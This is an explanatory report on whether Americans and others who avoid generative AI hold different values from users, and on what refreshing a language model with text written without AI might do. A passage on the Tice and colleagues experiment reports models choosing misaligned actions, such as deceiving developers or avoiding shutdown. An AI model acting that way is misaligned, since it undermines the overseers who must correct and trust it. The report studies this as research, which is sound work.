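# Do people who avoid generative AI hold different values from those who use it?

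## Why a language model might be updated with writing done without AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content on request; ChatGPT is the best-known example. The kind that produces text uses a language model, a program that developers train on a very large collection of books, web pages and other writing to predict the next word. This training gives the model facts and something like opinions. If a user asks whether abortion is ever justified, or whether hard work brings success, the reply will resemble what people had written on the matter before the developers stopped collecting text.

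People's views keep changing after a model's training data ends. A developer who wants a model to reflect what people think now needs newer writing, but language models produce a good deal of that writing. One idea is therefore to update the model with recent text that people wrote without AI. People who avoid generative AI altogether would presumably be overrepresented in that text. If they differ from everyone else in politics, religion, personal values or their view of technology, the updated model could pick up those differences.

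### How a model's opinions age

In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) measured how out of date language models are about people's values, using two long-running international surveys, the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. They collected 10,360 pairs of results from 72 countries, each pair covering the same question asked in the same country in an earlier and a later year, and had six models predict what share of the population would choose each answer. When the prompt named no year, the prediction was closest to the newest survey in only 46–48% of cases. Picking a survey year at random would do about as well for questions with two survey years and worse for questions with more, so the models lean towards the present only mildly, if at all. Canadian attitudes to abortion, for example, changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Meta's Llama-3.3-70B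 gave similar predictions for both years.

Naming the year in the prompt, an easy remedy to try, improved 20–44% of the predictions in the tests by Saha and colleagues but worsened a similar share. Newer models seem to have the same problem. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, placed models' answers on a two-dimensional map of national cultures. For GPT-5.5, naming the country reduced the distance to the true position from 0.55 to 0.19, and adding the year reduced it only to 0.18.

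By contrast, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) found in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* that models agree best with the latest wave of survey answers, perhaps because people today rate models' replies during training. Both findings can be true, because a model can fit the newest wave best overall and still fit an older year better on many individual questions. In any case, the latest World Values Survey wave ended in 2022, and a developer would want to capture opinion since then.

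### Why new web text is a poor source

A model updated with a fresh copy of the web, the obvious source of new text, partly relearns its own earlier output. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes how models draft public text, people choose what to publish, automated systems rank and filter it, and some of the result becomes training text for later models.

Repeatedly updating a language model with AI-written text narrows the range of opinions it expresses. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains why with a fair die. If someone rolls it ten times, there is about a one in six chance that they never roll a 2. If they then reweight the die to match those ten rolls, it will never show a 2 again. An opinion that few people hold can disappear from a model in the same way. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) adds that people may pick up a model's views and repeat them in writing that is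 used for the next round of training. Text that a person wrote and an AI polished may not be safe either. In the theoretical model of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a biased AI that rewrites people's messages to each other shifts the beliefs of the whole group.

A modest amount of AI text need not ruin a model. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) compared a model that kept learning from text written by a fixed generator with one that kept learning from its own latest output. The model learning from its own output ended up producing almost pure repetition, while the other suffered far less damage. For studying opinions, the main problem with AI text is that it is poor evidence of what people now think, however fluent it is.

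### Continued pretraining, step by step

A *value refresh* means training a language model further on recent human writing so that the model reflects current values. The developer does this through *continued pretraining*, which repeats the model's original task of predicting the next word, but on new text.

The developer first chooses the texts, which for the update considered here would be recent and written without AI (certifying that is a separate difficulty). Developers usually include some of the old training text too, so that the model keeps its earlier abilities. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), half of them new and half repeated from earlier training.

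The training program then goes through the texts token by token. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program compares this forecast with what the author in fact wrote. The penalty, averaged over all T positions, is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it).

Suppose a text reads "Letting a machine write your wedding speech is wrong", and the model had given "wrong" a probability of 0.10. The penalty at that word is −ln 0.10, or 2.30. The program then makes tiny changes to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that produce its forecasts, to make "wrong" more likely. Raising its probability to 0.11 would reduce the penalty to 2.21. Nobody labels the sentence as an opinion or tells the model to share it. But after training on many thousands of sentences that express similar views, the model will tend to express those views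 when it continues other sentences about machines and speeches, and it may also do so in its answers to users, because the same weights produce them.

Training on text produces a *base model*, which continues text but follows instructions poorly. The developer therefore adds *post-training*, which uses example conversations and comparisons between better and worse replies. To measure the effect of new texts, researchers ask the model the same questions before and after training on them.

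Most of this has precedents. *ProgressGym* (2024) describes continued pretraining of Llama 3 models on texts from the 13th to the 21st century, one model per century, followed by training on conversations that the researchers selected to carry no moral preferences. *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (2024) is closer to a value refresh, although it studied emotions rather than values. The researchers trained add-on modules on dated social-media posts, then asked the model the survey question that human respondents had answered. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood and colleagues (2025) found that showing a present-day model samples of period prose did not make its output resemble writing from that period. They tentatively concluded that simulating the outlook of another time may require pretraining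 on texts from that time.

### How a slanted corpus changes the answers

If training on a period's texts reproduces its outlook, it also reproduces its prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a set of models trained only on Polish writing from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller of the two models tested continued with an antisemitic stereotype, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This is only one prompt, and the corpus is extreme. A refresh would use ordinary recent writing, where any slant is milder, and proper experiments have tested that case.

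*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how further training on partisan text affects a language model's political leanings. It continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, separately on each of six similarly sized collections of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news outlets or the discussion site Reddit. The models took the political compass test before and after this training. The test has 62 statements and gives a social and an economic score, each between −10 and 10. The models' scores generally moved in the political direction of the text. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side. Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60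 after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after training on news, and training for longer on more partisan text did not drive the model to the extremes.

Feng and colleagues also split the collections at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office. In most cases, training on the later text left the model further from the centre than training on the earlier text did. This is the closest their study comes to a value refresh, because later text from the same kinds of source led the model to express different opinions. Both models are tiny by present standards and the compass test has many critics, so the direction of these shifts deserves more trust than their magnitude.

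In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, which had been trained on little Chinese text, on three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news matched to it by topic and date, and a random sample of Chinese web text. They then post-trained each resulting model in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. All three sets made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the largest effect. The choice of topic cannot explain the difference, because the matched news covered similar events. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles,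 it answered no and described China as a democratic country.

How far this applies to an update in English is unclear. A model trained on little Chinese text has few other Chinese texts to outweigh the new ones, whereas an English update would be added to a vast amount of existing text. The scripted articles also repeated the same phrases, which thousands of people writing their own blog posts and letters would not do.

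Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was *misaligned*, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered situations like those in the main questions but none like those in the held-out questions.

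| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding the documents late, by continued pretraining, also worked. With the documents depicting good behavior, the model made the misaligned choice 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout training.

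People who write without AI may also write about AI differently, and a model whose values are refreshed with their writing might pick up its expectations of AI behaviour from them. The experiment only partly supports this. Its documents portrayed what AI systems do rather than expressing an author's disapproval of AI. The added bad examples had a modest effect on the main questions and none on the held-out ones. The researchers also wrote thousands of documents for each main question, a concentration that no natural collection would have.

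Outside the laboratory, the evidence is correlational. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples of the training text of three openly documented model families. They compared the text's stance on eight policy issues with the models' answers and found an average correlation of 0.88. They state that this does not establish cause. Eight issues are also few data points for a correlation.

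Researchers disagree about which stage of training gives language models their political leanings. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of three model families on American policy questions, and traced the partisan pattern mainly to post-training. If this holds generally, updating the base model might matter less than the experiments suggest. However, Ceron and colleagues found the same political direction in most base models, though it was weaker. They point out that base models are bad at answering questions, so the weaker result may partly be due to how it was measured. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, found no significant correlation between models' leanings on US Supreme Court issues and their post-training text.

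The experiments give a firmer answer to the narrower question of whether a slant can survive post-training. Waight and colleagues measured their effect after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave their models identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. So post-training does not simply preserve the slant of the earlier text, and nobody can yet predict the final effect from the corpus alone.

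### Terms for comparing people and texts

Most of these experiments measured attitudes, although the discussion is about refreshing values. An *attitude* is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as AI or a government. A *value* is a general, fairly stable view of what matters in life, such as tradition or achievement. Two people can value achievement equally but have opposite attitudes to AI because one expects it to help her career and the other expects it to end his.

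A hypothetical survey of 100 users of generative AI and 100 people who have never used it illustrates the other distinction needed to interpret the evidence. Respondents say whether tradition is very important to them.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who say yes | 24 of 80 (30%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 36% |
| Non-users who say yes | 12 of 30 (40%) | 49 of 70 (70%) | 61% |

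The *raw gap*, the difference before controlling for anything, is 25 percentage points. Much of it arises because the non-users are older. The *adjusted gap*, the difference among people of similar age, is 10 points; a real study would also control for education, occupation and so on. A collection of texts reflects its authors' ages along with their values, so the raw gap is the better guide to what a model might absorb if nobody corrects for it. The adjusted gap helps show whether avoiding AI goes together with the value among otherwise similar people, but not which leads to which.

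Non-users of generative AI are easily confused with refusers. A *non-user* reports never using it, though a survey that asks only about the past month will also count people who tried ChatGPT once last year. A *refuser* is a non-user who could use it and chooses not to, such as an illustrator who has the software on her computer and will not open it. An elderly man with no internet connection is a non-user but not a refuser.

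*Unassisted writing* is text written without AI, whatever its author's other habits. A programmer who has AI write code all day may write all his own letters, and those letters belong in a value refresh as much as the illustrator's do. The opinions of people who refuse AI may register strongly if most unassisted text comes from people like the illustrator, but hardly at all if most comes from people like the programmer. Choosing unassisted text may therefore also favor particular opinions, depending on who wrote it.

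## How many people do not use generative AI, and why

In recent surveys, the share of American adults who do not use AI ranges from 16% to 51%. The highest figure comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Pew, a non-partisan research organisation, asked "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", and 51% said no. A month later, interviewers for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) telephoned 1,397 adults, read out eight activities such as researching a topic or creating images, and asked whether they had used AI tools for any of them. 27% said they had never used AI tools. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May poll of 1,505 adults by Elon University, in which 65% had used a large language model in the past week,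 leaving 35% who had not.

These results cannot all describe the same behaviour. The share of people who never use AI should be smaller than the share who have not used it in the past week, because the second group includes the first. Yet Pew's 51% is 16 points above Elon's 35%. Sampling error is far too small to explain the differences, since Pew's margin of error is 1.6 points and Quinnipiac's is 3.3.

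### Why the counts differ

Other polls help identify the cause. Ipsos (2026) ran a poll with the research institute Epoch AI, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two rounds of an online panel. The polling company Verasight asked about AI twice, in its *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) and *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026).

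| Survey | Date | What people reported | Non-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Feb 2026 | Whether they "ever use" an AI chatbot | 51% |
| Ipsos | Mar 2026 | Which listed AI services they had used in the past week | 49% |
| Verasight | Sep 2025 | Whether they had asked an AI chatbot a question in the past month | 41% |
| Rainie and Anderson | May 2026 | Whether they had used a large language model in the past week | 35% |
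| Quinnipiac University | Mar 2026 | Whether they had used AI tools for any of eight activities | 27% |
| Verasight | May 2026 | How often they use AI in day-to-day life | 27% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–Mar 2026 | How often they "use or interact with" AI, past month | 16% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Jun–Jul 2026 | The same | 21% |

Much of the spread comes from what people count as AI. Annenberg, which asked about any interaction with AI, reported the lowest figures for non-use even though its question covered only a month. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above many of their results. In Pew Research Center's survey, 60% of adults said they read these summaries and 49% said they used chatbots, so at least 11% read the summaries without using a chatbot. Pew counts these people as non-users, but they could truthfully tell Annenberg that they had interacted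 with AI.

Some people count seeing a search summary as using a chatbot. When Ipsos asked people who reported using Google's Gemini how they had reached it, 47% said they had seen a summary in ordinary Google results and 39% said they had typed a question into Gemini itself. This may explain part of the difference between the Pew and Elon polls. They found almost the same share using ChatGPT (44% and 43%), although Pew asked about use at any time and Elon about the past week. For Gemini, the figures were 24% and 38%.

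The tense of the question matters too. "Do you ever use" suggests a habit, so someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2024 and lost interest can answer no. That person could not truthfully give the answer Quinnipiac recorded, that they had never used AI tools. Naming a concrete activity probably also helps people remember. In 2025 Verasight, like Pew, asked about chatbots, but it asked whether people had put a question to one in a specific month. It found 10 points fewer non-users than Pew, five months earlier. Quinnipiac's 27% may also be a little low because its interviewers did not offer "never" as an answer, so people had to volunteer it, and another 4% gave no clear answer.

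The samples also differ, but this cannot be the main reason the estimates differ. Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, interviewed 189 of the respondents by telephone, and adjusts its results to match how often the population uses the internet. An online poll that takes less care will miss some people who are rarely online and hardly ever use chatbots. But Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers, which also reaches people without internet access, and it found about half as many non-users as Pew.

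Even two polls about the past week differ. Ipsos found 49% non-use in March, and Elon found 35% in May. Growth in use explains little of the gap, since Elon's figure for weekly use rose from 52% to 65% over more than a year, or two or three points every ten weeks. The rest must come from the wording or from who took part. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) also gives 65% for the same five days in May, but it probably draws on the same interviews as Elon's report, so the match is weak confirmation.

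All these polls depend on people who agree to take part. Pew's cumulative response rate, which accounts for people who declined to join the panel or later left it, is 3%. If people who avoid AI also tend to avoid surveys, the true share of non-users is higher than the poll estimates.

Non-use is also not entirely stable. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in its two rounds, and the share who reported no AI use in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. The correlation between the two rounds in how often people said they used AI was 0.66. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to the others. Some people had presumably stopped using AI for a while, and others may have changed their minds about what counts as using it.

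The polls suggest that about half of American adults do not regularly use chatbots and that about a quarter have never knowingly used an AI tool. An even larger share, roughly 70%, had not used AI for writing by March 2026. In Quinnipiac's poll, 28% had used AI to write something for them. Ipsos found that 59% of people who had used AI in the past week had at some point used it to write or edit text, which comes to about 30% of all adults. That 30% is slightly too low because it leaves out people who had used AI for writing but had not used it at all that week. The two polls agree closely about writing, though they disagree widely about how many people do not use AI.

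### Who the non-users are

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, break down Pew's figure by age and race.

| Group | Never use chatbots |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 34% |
| Aged 30–49 | 39% |
| Aged 50–64 | 58% |
| Aged 65 and over | 77% |
| White | 54% |
| Black | 51% |
| Hispanic | 50% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 29% |

Age makes the largest difference to whether people use chatbots, but most non-users are under 65. About a quarter of Pew's respondents were 65 or over, and at a non-use rate of 77% they would make up a little under 40% of non-users. A third of adults under 30 also never use chatbots. Using chatbots does not imply approving of AI, since adults under 30 use them most but are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

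The racial difference is mainly between Asian Americans and everyone else. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) state in *Americans and AI 2026* that it persists among people of similar gender, age, income and education. Chatbot use also rises with income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 66% of upper-income adults. Men and women now use chatbots at similar rates (50% and 47%), although men were 11 points ahead in 2024.

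Quinnipiac found a similar pattern using a stricter definition of non-users, people who had never used AI tools. They made up 33% of people without a four-year college degree, compared with 16% of graduates. The share was 38% in households with incomes below $50,000 and 7% in those above $200,000. People of different ages, incomes and education levels held different views long before chatbots existed, so a raw gap in values between users and non-users will partly reflect those differences.

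### The reasons they give

Pew asked the 2,502 non-users in its survey whether each of five possible reasons for not using chatbots was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason.

| Reason | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
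| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them for it | 3% | 11% |

The percentages of non-users who gave each major reason add up to 191%, so the average non-user gave almost two. Distrust of companies that handle personal data and distrust of chatbots' answers are both common reasons, while embarrassment is rare.

"Not interested" is the most common reason and the hardest to interpret. A retired plumber who cannot think of anything to ask a chatbot would choose it. An illustrator who believes that the developers stole her work might choose it too, because Pew's list had no moral objection and did not mention jobs, the environment or religion. The survey therefore cannot show how many people avoid AI on principle, and their values seem most likely to differ from those of users.

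Gottfried and colleagues report that 67% of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who said it was not at all likely. Another 16% thought it somewhat likely, 5% very or extremely likely, and 12% were unsure. The non-users who answered "not at all likely" make up about a fifth of all American adults, but their answer could reflect indifference as easily as conviction.

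### Choosing not to use AI and being unable to

An Italian survey separates refusers, who choose not to use AI, from people who are held back, which Pew's list does not do. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025. Respondents saw a list of chatbots, and the 373 who had used none of them in the past 12 months were counted as non-users. Of these, 222 (59.5%) were deliberate non-users, who preferred not to use chatbots or saw no use for them. The other 151 (40.5%) did not know that chatbots existed or did not know how to use them.

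The two groups also differed in what might persuade them to start. Both wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability, but 70.2% of those who lacked knowledge or skill wanted help with understanding and using chatbots. Only 12.6% of that group said they had no interest at all in future use, compared with 31.9% of the deliberate non-users, so most people in both groups did not rule it out completely.

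The Italian split is at best a rough guide, because people chose to take part after seeing the survey on social media, in messaging apps or in the press. Of those who took part, 69% were graduates, compared with about 15% of Italians, and four in five used chatbots. A survey that spreads online will reach few people who struggle with technology, so the true share held back is probably above 40.5%. As a check, the researchers weighted the results by age, gender and region, which changed little, but they did not weight by education, where the sample differed most from the population.

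The gap between men and women is wider in Italy than in the United States, where they now use generative AI at almost the same rate. Italian women had 60% lower odds of using chatbots (the number of users divided by the number of non-users) than men of similar age, education, income and region. After the researchers also allowed for experience with older tools such as machine translation, the gap was 5 percentage points among people under 35 and 17 points among those 65 and over. Savoldi and colleagues also cite research from Norway in which female students used chatbots less often than male students and felt a stronger need to learn how to use them properly. This suggests that a lack of skill or confidence may explain some non-use even among young, educated people.

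American surveys show signs of the same division. In Pew's survey, 13% of adults had heard nothing about chatbots, including 30% of people 65 and over and 5% of those under 30. If none of that 13% use chatbots, they make up about a quarter of non-users, and they can hardly have chosen to avoid them. Among non-users in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, about 26% had heard a lot or a great deal about AI, while 47% had heard little or nothing.

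However, non-users do not divide neatly into the Italian categories. Among Pew's non-users, 83% gave a lack of interest as a major or minor reason and 55% gave not knowing how, so at least 38% gave both. People with no interest in chatbots have little reason to learn how they work, and people who find them confusing may prefer to say they are not interested. The deliberate group is also mixed, because Savoldi and colleagues include in it both people who see no use for a chatbot and people who may object to it strongly.

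If the Italian proportions held in the United States, about 30% of adults would be refusers by Pew's count of non-users and 16% by Quinnipiac's. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the size of the group depends on the survey question.

An average over all non-users can hide differences between those who deliberately avoid generative AI and those held back from using it. Suppose a survey asks whether society is changing too fast, and 80% of the deliberate non-users agree but only 30% of those held back do. With the Italian proportions, the average for all non-users is 0.595 × 80% + 0.405 × 30%, or about 60%. If 60% of users also agree, the survey will show no gap between users and non-users, even though the deliberate non-users are 20 points above the users and the others are 30 points below.

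## Political orientation

American Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use chatbots. In the February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats ever use them, counting independents who lean towards each party. At work, however, Democrats use AI more than Republicans.

### The gap in use at work

Bloom and Makridis (2026) studied this gap in *The Politics of AI*, using data from the Gallup Workforce Panel, whose members Gallup surveys repeatedly about their jobs. Their main sample is 17,369 workers aged 25 to 65, who gave 34,749 sets of answers over four rounds in 2024 and 2025. Gallup asked "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role", and the table gives the share who answered daily or a few times a week. The 2026 figures come from the abstract of a revised version of the paper.

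| Quarter | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 13.2% | 9.6% | 3.6 |
| April–June 2025 | 21.4% | 15.5% | 5.9 |
| July–September 2025 | 24.3% | 19.8% | 4.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 27.8% | 22.5% | 5.3 |
| January–March 2026 | 30.1% | 25% | 5.1 |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans widened only between the first two rounds, although Bloom and Makridis describe it as widening. Since then it has stayed around five points while use has grown in both parties. In relative terms it has narrowed. Democrats were 38% more likely than Republicans to be frequent users in 2024 and 20% more likely in early 2026.

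The partisan gap is larger for non-use than for frequent use. Over the four survey rounds to the end of 2025, 65% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats used AI at work once a year at most, which Bloom and Makridis count as never. Republicans were 41% of the whole sample, so they made up about 45% of these non-users.

### What happens when similar workers are compared

The Democratic and Republican workers in this sample differed in more than politics. Of the Democrats, 57% had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans. The Democrats were also younger on average (42 compared with 46) and more likely to work from home at least part of the time.

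To separate party from these differences, Bloom and Makridis used a regression of the form

frequent use = a + b × Democrat + controls + error,

where frequent use is 1 for a frequent user and 0 for anyone else, and Democrat is 1 for a Democrat and 0 for a Republican. The number b is then the Democrats' lead among people who are alike on the controls. Every version also allows for the quarter in which the person answered. The sample sizes and coefficients indicate that education, occupation and industry each entered the regression separately before all the controls entered together.

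| Controls | Democrats' lead (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Age, sex, race, children and marriage | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Education | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Occupation | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Industry | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| All of these | −2.1 | 0.9 |

Adjusting for education alone cuts the Democrats' lead in frequent use from 4.8 points to the 0.8 in the table, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The published figures can be used to check this. Compared with workers who never went to college, graduates were 16.2 points more likely to be frequent users, and people with some college education were 5.3 points more likely. The share of graduates was 27 points higher among Democrats, and the share with only some college was 7 points lower. Education should therefore give Democrats a lead of 0.27 × 16.2 − 0.07 × 5.3, or about 4.0 points, which matches the reduction.

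Occupation and industry matter because language models can help with more of the work in some jobs than in others. Bloom and Makridis scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that people could finish in half the time with a language model. Tasks that also required other software counted half. Democrats worked in occupations with slightly higher scores (0.459 against 0.433 at the end of 2025), but the difference nearly disappeared among people in the same industry with similar education and backgrounds.

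The three job-related controls overlap because many of the occupations where AI is useful require a degree. The separate reductions in the table add up to 10.4 points, but the Democrats' lead falls by only 6.9 points when all the controls are included together. That is more than the original lead of 4.8 points, so a Democrat is 2.1 points *less* likely to be a frequent user than a Republican of the same age, education and background in the same broad occupation and industry.

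The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the evidence that the gap disappears. The reversal's 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.9 to −0.3, and the last regression uses only 27,011 of the 34,749 sets of answers, presumably because the others lacked an occupation or industry code. The occupational groups are also broad enough to put lawyers and paralegals together, so Democrats and Republicans may still be doing different jobs within them. When Bloom and Makridis replaced the yes-or-no measure with a scale from 0 (never) to 10 (daily), the Democrats' lead fell from 0.67 to 0.13 after controlling for education alone, and to −0.10 with all the controls, which is not distinguishable from zero. The revised abstract reports the same reversal with data to early 2026, but this is mostly the same data, and the study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

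Bloom and Makridis conclude that the party gap reflects where people work and what skills they have rather than ideological resistance to AI. The regressions support the claim about work and skills better than the claim about ideology. Political values may influence whether someone goes to university and which career they choose. If so, controlling for education and occupation removes part of the influence of values. The result still makes it unlikely that many Republicans avoid AI at work because they are Republicans. For a collection of texts, however, the relevant gap is the raw one, before these controls.

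### Limits of the workplace data

Gallup told respondents that AI means a computer doing or enhancing a task "normally performed by a person". A warehouse worker who uses a sorting robot or an accountant whose software flags unusual payments could therefore report using AI without using generative AI. If Republicans are more likely to have jobs with these older kinds of automation, the true party gap in generative AI use is larger than the one Gallup measured.

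Democrats and Republicans seem to use AI for somewhat different tasks at work. Among workers who used AI at least a few times a year, 49.7% of Democrats and 41.7% of Republicans used it to generate ideas, and 51.2% and 43.8% used it to consolidate information. Republicans more often used it to deal with customers (22.1% against 14.5%) and to make predictions (14.5% against 8.7%). Gallup's list of activities did not include writing, but generating ideas and consolidating information are close to it, so Democrats' work documents may be somewhat more likely to contain AI text.

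Employers also partly decide whether people use AI at work. Democrats were about nine percentage points more likely to say that their organisation had introduced AI tools. Someone whose employer expects staff to use a chatbot may use it often without liking AI.

The treatment of independents is another possible weakness, because a record 45% of Americans call themselves independent, according to Gallup. Bloom and Makridis assigned each independent to the party that person had most recently named in an earlier round, and dropped those who had never named one. This removed 19,333 of 60,062 responses. The remaining sample was 59% Democratic, compared with about 52% of people with a party in Pew's survey of all adults, counting independents who lean towards a party. The choice seems to matter little for the gap. When independents are counted as a separate group, 26.3% of them were frequent users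 at the end of 2025, compared with 22.2% of Republicans and 27.6% of Democrats.

### Use outside work

The workplace gap apparently does not extend to the rest of life. The best available check is Pew's question about chatbots, which covers use for any purpose. The parties differ by one point on it, well within the margin of error of a little over two points for each party. But Pew asked whether people ever use chatbots, and Gallup's frequent users are a smaller group, so Democrats could still be ahead in frequent personal use.

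Equal use by the two parties is a little surprising, because Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of Democrats had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 39% of Republicans. Democrats also ought to use chatbots more if they are younger and better educated than Republicans in the general population, as they are in the Gallup sample. Democrats may use chatbots slightly less than Republicans of the same age and education, which would fit the reversal in the workplace data, but this is a guess because Gottfried and colleagues do not give an adjusted party gap.

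There is no visible party gap in whether Americans use chatbots. Republicans might have been expected to avoid them more, because research by Hall, Westwood and Grimmer, cited by Bloom and Makridis, found that Americans of both parties saw a left-wing slant in popular AI systems.

### Opinions of AI

Opinions about AI have changed much more than use of it. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) compared several years of Pew surveys that asked whether the growing use of AI made people more concerned than excited. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned, and the Republican figure was about 15 points higher, according to Tech Brew (2025). By 2023, concern had risen to 46% among Democrats and 59% among Republicans. In June 2025, it was 51% among Democrats and 50% among Republicans. The gap closed after 2023 because Democrats became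 more concerned and Republicans became less so.

In Pew's 2026 survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in how both the US government and American companies would handle AI. Some 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In 2024, Republicans had been the more doubtful party, with 70% lacking confidence compared with 54% of Democrats. In 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans were not confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, whereas there had been no meaningful difference between the parties in 2024.

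Other polls show the same change. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on online surveys in which the share with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans between late 2024 and the summer of 2026. The latest survey's 5,154 respondents came from a commercial online pool rather than a random sample. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score in an annual Harris poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. In the same poll, according to The Washington Times (2026), 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

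The obvious explanation is the change of president in January 2025, and a Pew survey that March, which Anderson and Bishop also describe, supports it. In the survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The pattern reversed for the European Union, which 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted. People with a fixed view of AI regulation would not answer this way, so many respondents must have been judging the government in question.

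A new president cannot explain everything, since Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president. The parties also disagree about AI less than the questions on trust suggest. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. In Pew's 2026 survey, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years.

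Democrats have thus become the more distrustful party without using AI less. Independents are similar. In an April 2026 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable view of AI, although independents used AI at work more than Republicans did (Fox News, 2026). Party differences in opinion about AI are therefore not a reliable guide to who avoids it. These differences also change quickly. Among Americans worried about AI, Republicans outnumbered Democrats in 2023, but by 2025 the numbers were about equal.

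Democrats and Republicans may also be starting to differ in how likely they think they are to lose their jobs to technology or AI. Bloom and Makridis found that, up to the end of 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference that could easily be chance. In their revised abstract, they report a gap of 4.2 points by early 2026.

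### Ideology, other countries and refusers

These surveys report AI use by party but not by ideology, for which party is only a rough substitute. A libertarian software entrepreneur and a farmer who thinks technology is ruining family life may both vote Republican, and a trade unionist who wants AI kept out of film studios may vote for the same party as the engineers who build it. If people like these differ in their use of AI, the differences could cancel out within each party and produce the equal figures Pew found. Updating a model with text by non-users could then change the slant of its answers on tradition or markets, even if those non-users were evenly split between the parties.

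The figures are also all American, and Bloom and Makridis leave other countries to future research. If they are right that education and occupation produce the gap at work, then in any country frequent users should be more common among supporters of the parties that graduates vote for, whatever those parties think of AI. The American figures on trust would not apply elsewhere in the same way, because they depend so much on who is in power.

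No known study examines the politics of people who refuse to use AI. Gallup's February 2026 poll included a similar group. Fortune (2026) reports that many of the workers in the poll who did not use AI preferred to work without it or had ethical objections, but their party preference is not known.

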